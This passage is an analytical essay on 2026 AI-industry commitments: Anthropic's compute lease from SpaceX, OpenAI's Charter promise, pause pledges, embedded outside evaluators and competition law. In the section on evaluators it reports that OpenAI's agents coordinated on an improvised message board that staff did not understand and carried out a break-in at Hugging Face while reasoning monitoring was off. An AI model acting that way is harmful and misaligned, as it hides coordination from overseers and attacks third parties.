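Just after the May announcement, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computing power "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg notes that the press release contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison assumed Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

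Musk later also said that SpaceX had agreed only to a 180-day lease and had itself requested the short term, according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. SpaceX's filing did not mention this. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce.

The filings are better evidence of the terms than Musk's posts, because investors can sue a company that misdescribes an important contract in a filing. If the contracts contain no condition about harm, SpaceX would break them by cutting Anthropic off during the initial periods. After that, SpaceX could give 90 days' notice for any reason, including a change of mind by Musk, so a condition about harm would matter mainly if it let SpaceX switch off the machines at once.

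A right to cut off a dangerous tenant could be a useful safeguard if an independent body decided when to use it. A competitor with that right could also use it to punish the tenant for a successful product launch. Anthropic would then have to consider Musk's opinion of its AI whenever it made a controversial decision, even if he never used the right.

### Who depends on whom

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power, its largest operating expense, and earned $11.6 billion in revenue. At that ratio, $3.1 billion of monthly capacity would support more than $6 billion of monthly revenue. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic uses some of its chips to train new models and could switch them to serving paying customers in an emergency.

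SpaceX also has a lot to lose. It disclosed that a customer it called "Customer B" provided 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026). The second-largest customer, which may have been US government agencies combined, provided 16.6 per cent. SpaceX's AI division, which had lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter, made its first profit in the third.

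Each company's leverage depends on how quickly it could replace the other. When chips are scarce, SpaceX could soon find another tenant, while Anthropic would have to turn customers away. In a glut, Anthropic could rent elsewhere and SpaceX would have expensive machines earning nothing. If SpaceX could relet only half the capacity at the same price, it would lose about $1.55 billion a month in rent. Musk has predicted that many of the more than 200 companies that rent out AI computing power will fail, because lenders have become reluctant to finance them.

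In late 2026, Anthropic looked more exposed over the following few months, because 90 days is a short time to replace so many chips. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, 20 of them rented from a rival, and can add five each quarter from other suppliers. If the rival gives three months' notice, the developer drops to 85 units when the lease ends and needs nine more months to get back to 100. With a year's notice, it could add 20 units before the lease ended and would never fall below 100.

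Anthropic has been reducing this risk by also renting from smaller suppliers, such as Nscale and Lambda, and by starting a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find land and power for data centres and lease the capacity to Anthropic. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts that circulated on X in November, Anthropic would not extend the SpaceX deal beyond the middle of 2027. Musk told a conference the same month that Anthropic was very likely to stay and wanted much more capacity. Anthropic has confirmed neither account, and Musk has an interest in reassuring SpaceX's shareholders.

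The arrangement also puts Anthropic's models on machines that a competitor owns. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing, said the company would use Colossus to run finished models. That is safer than training there, because an owner who copied a released model would learn less about what Anthropic planned next. But a copy of any leading model would still be valuable to a rival.

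### Whether the rent finances a competitor

At full capacity Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, which SpaceX can spend on better Grok models. Critics raised the same worry when Anthropic took money from Gulf states, though here Anthropic is the one paying. But SpaceX can't train Grok on chips that are serving Anthropic's customers. If SpaceX comes to prefer renting out chips to doing AI research, it will be Anthropic's supplier instead of its competitor.

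Reports of SpaceX's internal decisions offer some support for the hope that it is becoming a supplier. In August, Musk renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times investigation summarised in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. He reportedly cared more about how much revenue each chip earned than about test scores. In September, SpaceX dropped its AI companions project, and in November it broke up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. That month the president of its AI division told staff they were falling behind Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*.

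SpaceX may still be competing despite these cuts. It moved engineers from another project, Digital Optimus, to work on Grok's core abilities, possibly to concentrate on the product that competes most directly with Anthropic's Claude. A product can also continue after its team is broken up. SpaceX said in May that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

How much the deal holds back Grok depends on which chips Anthropic rents. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own models, because the building contained several generations of chips and its connections to SpaceX's other sites were too slow. Renting it out therefore brought in money without holding Grok back much. SpaceX uses Colossus II for training, so renting capacity there to Anthropic is more likely to hold Grok back.

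Anthropic also adds less to its competitor's resources than it pays in rent, since SpaceX could have found other customers. Google, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month. If other tenants would have paid $2.5 billion a month for the chips Anthropic uses, Anthropic's rent of $3.1 billion a month brings SpaceX an extra $600 million. If the chips would have stood idle, almost all the rent is extra.

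SpaceX can also take back the capacity for its own use. Its May filing said such deals let it earn money from unused chips while "still permitting reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives". A supplier that keeps its data centres, its engineers and the right to cancel can become a full competitor again within months, and it will have collected rent in the meantime. For Anthropic, the deal is still easy to justify if the capacity earns it more than the rent helps Grok. It would be harder to justify if Anthropic thought SpaceX was likely to release a dangerous model, because everyone would bear that risk.

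### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

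A developer's pledge to stop competing and help the leading project could reduce danger by leaving one fewer competitor and giving the leader more people and computing power for safety work. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, removing one of five bitter rivals lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent when no team knows any team's capability. The model does not count any help the departing team gives the others. The benefit could be larger if the departing team was the leader's closest rival.

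The Charter does not specify who decides whether a project is value-aligned, how cautious it has to be, or how likely it is to succeed. In practice OpenAI would decide, although it would lose its business by ruling that a project qualified. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor each have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. The competitor meets the Charter's typical condition for OpenAI to step aside, but OpenAI can reply that it expects to get there first. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. As long as its leaders are that optimistic, OpenAI can find a reason not to step aside.

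OpenAI has never publicly withdrawn the promise but no longer draws attention to it. Euronews (2026) noted that OpenAI did not mention stepping aside for another project in the new principles it published in April. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that these principles guided its work. The Charter was still on its website in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates that monitors the company.

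The Charter also has some legal standing. In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and its non-profit parent still appoints and can remove the directors. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it agreed that the new corporation would adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI deleted the promise, but they would find it much harder to prove that a particular competitor was value-aligned and that OpenAI therefore had to help it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the promise and to explain how it has prepared to keep it.

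The Charter promises help only to projects whose values OpenAI shares. OpenAI would presumably keep racing against a state laboratory that planned to entrench its own government, however carefully that laboratory tested its models. That is reasonable, since helping the laboratory win would help entrench the government. But this limit means the promise can only ease a race between developers that already trust each other's aims. It might even alarm a rival outside that group, which would face two leading companies working together.

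### Pledges to slow down

A pledge to slow down can include rivals with different values because it doesn't require anyone to help them win. But a company that keeps the pledge may lose its position in the race. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it rewrote this policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

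Suppose a developer is willing to pause only while it stays at least three months ahead. If it leads by six months, it can pause for up to three months while its rivals keep going. If it leads by three months or less, it won't pause at all, however badly its safeguards have fallen behind. The new policy therefore offers the least protection in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to skimp on safety.

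There is still a case for the change. Anthropic might have broken the old promise the first time it was hard to keep, and a promise the company means to keep is more useful than one it doesn't. An unconditional pause also gives a rival no reason to pause, because the rival benefits whether or not it does. But the new condition lets Anthropic judge both how large its lead is and whether that lead is significant, so outsiders can't easily tell when it has broken its promise.

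In September, Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step of Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown, which is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement. But if the others slowed down together and Meta did not, Meta could use the time to catch up.

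At a conference in September, Altman also criticised companies for saying they would slow down or act responsibly only if others did, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Later that month, he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for global standards, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

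Whether a company is making an excuse when it waits for others to slow down depends on the incentives the companies face. In a stag hunt, where each company does best if both slow down but loses out if it slows down alone, a company that says "we will slow down if you do" is offering what both need. But two companies can sincerely make that offer and still race for years, because neither has said what counts as slowing down, who will check, or who goes first. The pledge becomes useful once it sets a date for slowing down and a test of whether each company has done so.

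In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI proposed a test that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which brings its position closer to the conditional pledges Altman had criticised. It also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should commit to the same.

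The proposed thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Perplexity is precise and takes little computation to measure, but the score depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into pieces. A company could also publish the score of a weaker model than its best. For a fair comparison, outsiders would have to run the same secret text through every company's strongest model.

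OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is better evidence of restraint than a speech, because a company that wasn't serious about restraint would be less likely to accept that disadvantage. However, OpenAI had just had serious trouble controlling its own AI agents, so it may have needed to pause for its own sake, and the pause doesn't show that it would also stop when only outsiders were worried.

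### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who can test only a company's released products cannot tell whether it has kept a promise about models it is still developing. An evaluator working inside the company can compare its list of training runs with the use of its computers, test unreleased models directly, check whether safeguards are switched on, and ask employees whether the official account is true. The evaluator can then publish a conclusion without revealing the company's secrets.

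This could help even with an honest company, because a company can't keep a promise to stop when its models misbehave if it doesn't know that they are misbehaving. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 2026, and staff who noticed it did not understand what it meant. OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on the evaluations concerned.

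METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has begun this kind of work at Anthropic. Six of its employees have access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, and certain confidential information can be blacked out. METR estimated in November, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast on test tasks since October 2025. It found no evidence that AI was making highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. Competitors need such findings to know whether Anthropic is slowing down, and would have little reason to believe them if they came from Anthropic alone.

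OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The rules cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Because METR also works at another company, it could eventually compare the two without showing either one the other's secrets.

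A clean report should reassure a competitor more when the evaluators are more likely to notice a breach. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company is secretly breaking its pledge. If the evaluators would notice 60 per cent of breaches and they report none, the competitor should lower its estimate to about 15 per cent. If blacked-out documents mean they would notice 20 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 26 per cent.

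Evaluators also cannot inspect a project they do not know about, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings are embarrassing. In June, Anthropic itself called for binding audits of the most advanced models, The Decoder reported. Democrats in Congress plan to start pursuing a law on independent testing in January 2027. Until such a law passes, a competitor should watch especially for any sign that a company has narrowed its evaluators' access or sent them away.

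### What competition law allows

An agreement among developers to slow down could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on agreements to limit output. A pact not to release models above a certain capability could look like one. Good motives are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

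European regulators also treat technical progress as a form of competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. That agreement held back a technology that protected the public. Judges might well view an agreement between AI developers to hold back potentially dangerous technology differently, but a company's lawyers could not be sure of that in advance.

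Competition law allows much of what the developers have promised. Each company can decide on its own to pause. Several can separately hire the same evaluator, as long as the evaluator does not pass their commercial plans between them. They can usually share accident reports and develop common safety tests, because courts weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition. They can also jointly ask legislators to impose a slowdown on all of them.

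The limits that Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on carry the greatest legal risk. Even a public offer to slow down if competitors do could look like an invitation to collude. The companies could ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, or ask Congress for an exemption. A government rule would be safer than either, and it would also bind companies such as Meta that see no need for an agreement.

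### Which promises cost something to break

| Arrangement | Who could enforce it | What leaving or breaking it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX | Courts | Damages during the initial periods; later, 90 days' notice |
| OpenAI's promise to assist another project | Perhaps the attorneys general of California and Delaware | A possible legal dispute, and embarrassment |
| Anthropic's policy on pausing | Mainly Anthropic, which can rewrite it | Criticism, and perhaps some staff |
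| Altman's and Amodei's public pledges | Nobody directly | Criticism |
| Access for embedded evaluators | The evaluators, as far as their agreements allow | A visible loss of outside approval |
| Safety frameworks under California law | The state's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation |

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that the framework OpenAI published to comply with the law is weaker than its older, voluntary one. For example, the new framework omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability. The fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every 11 minutes in the second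 quarter of 2026.

A company that distrusts its partner should get every important term into the contract and give no weight to what the partner's chief executive says online. If it rents computers from a rival, it needs enough notice of termination to find replacements, and someone other than the rival to judge any accusation of misconduct. It should also encrypt its models and keep unreleased ones off the rival's computers.

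A developer that agrees to slow down should ask its rival in return for a pledge with a measurable trigger, evaluators whom the rival can't quietly dismiss, and a penalty large enough to deter a breach. Each company could leave a deposit with an independent body and forfeit it if evaluators find a breach. If breaking the pledge would be worth $2 billion, the deposit has to exceed about $3.3 billion when evaluators have a 60 per cent chance of noticing, and $10 billion when they have a 20 per cent chance. Lawyers would first have to clear the scheme with competition authorities, and it would not stop a company that expected the breach to win it a decisive advantage.
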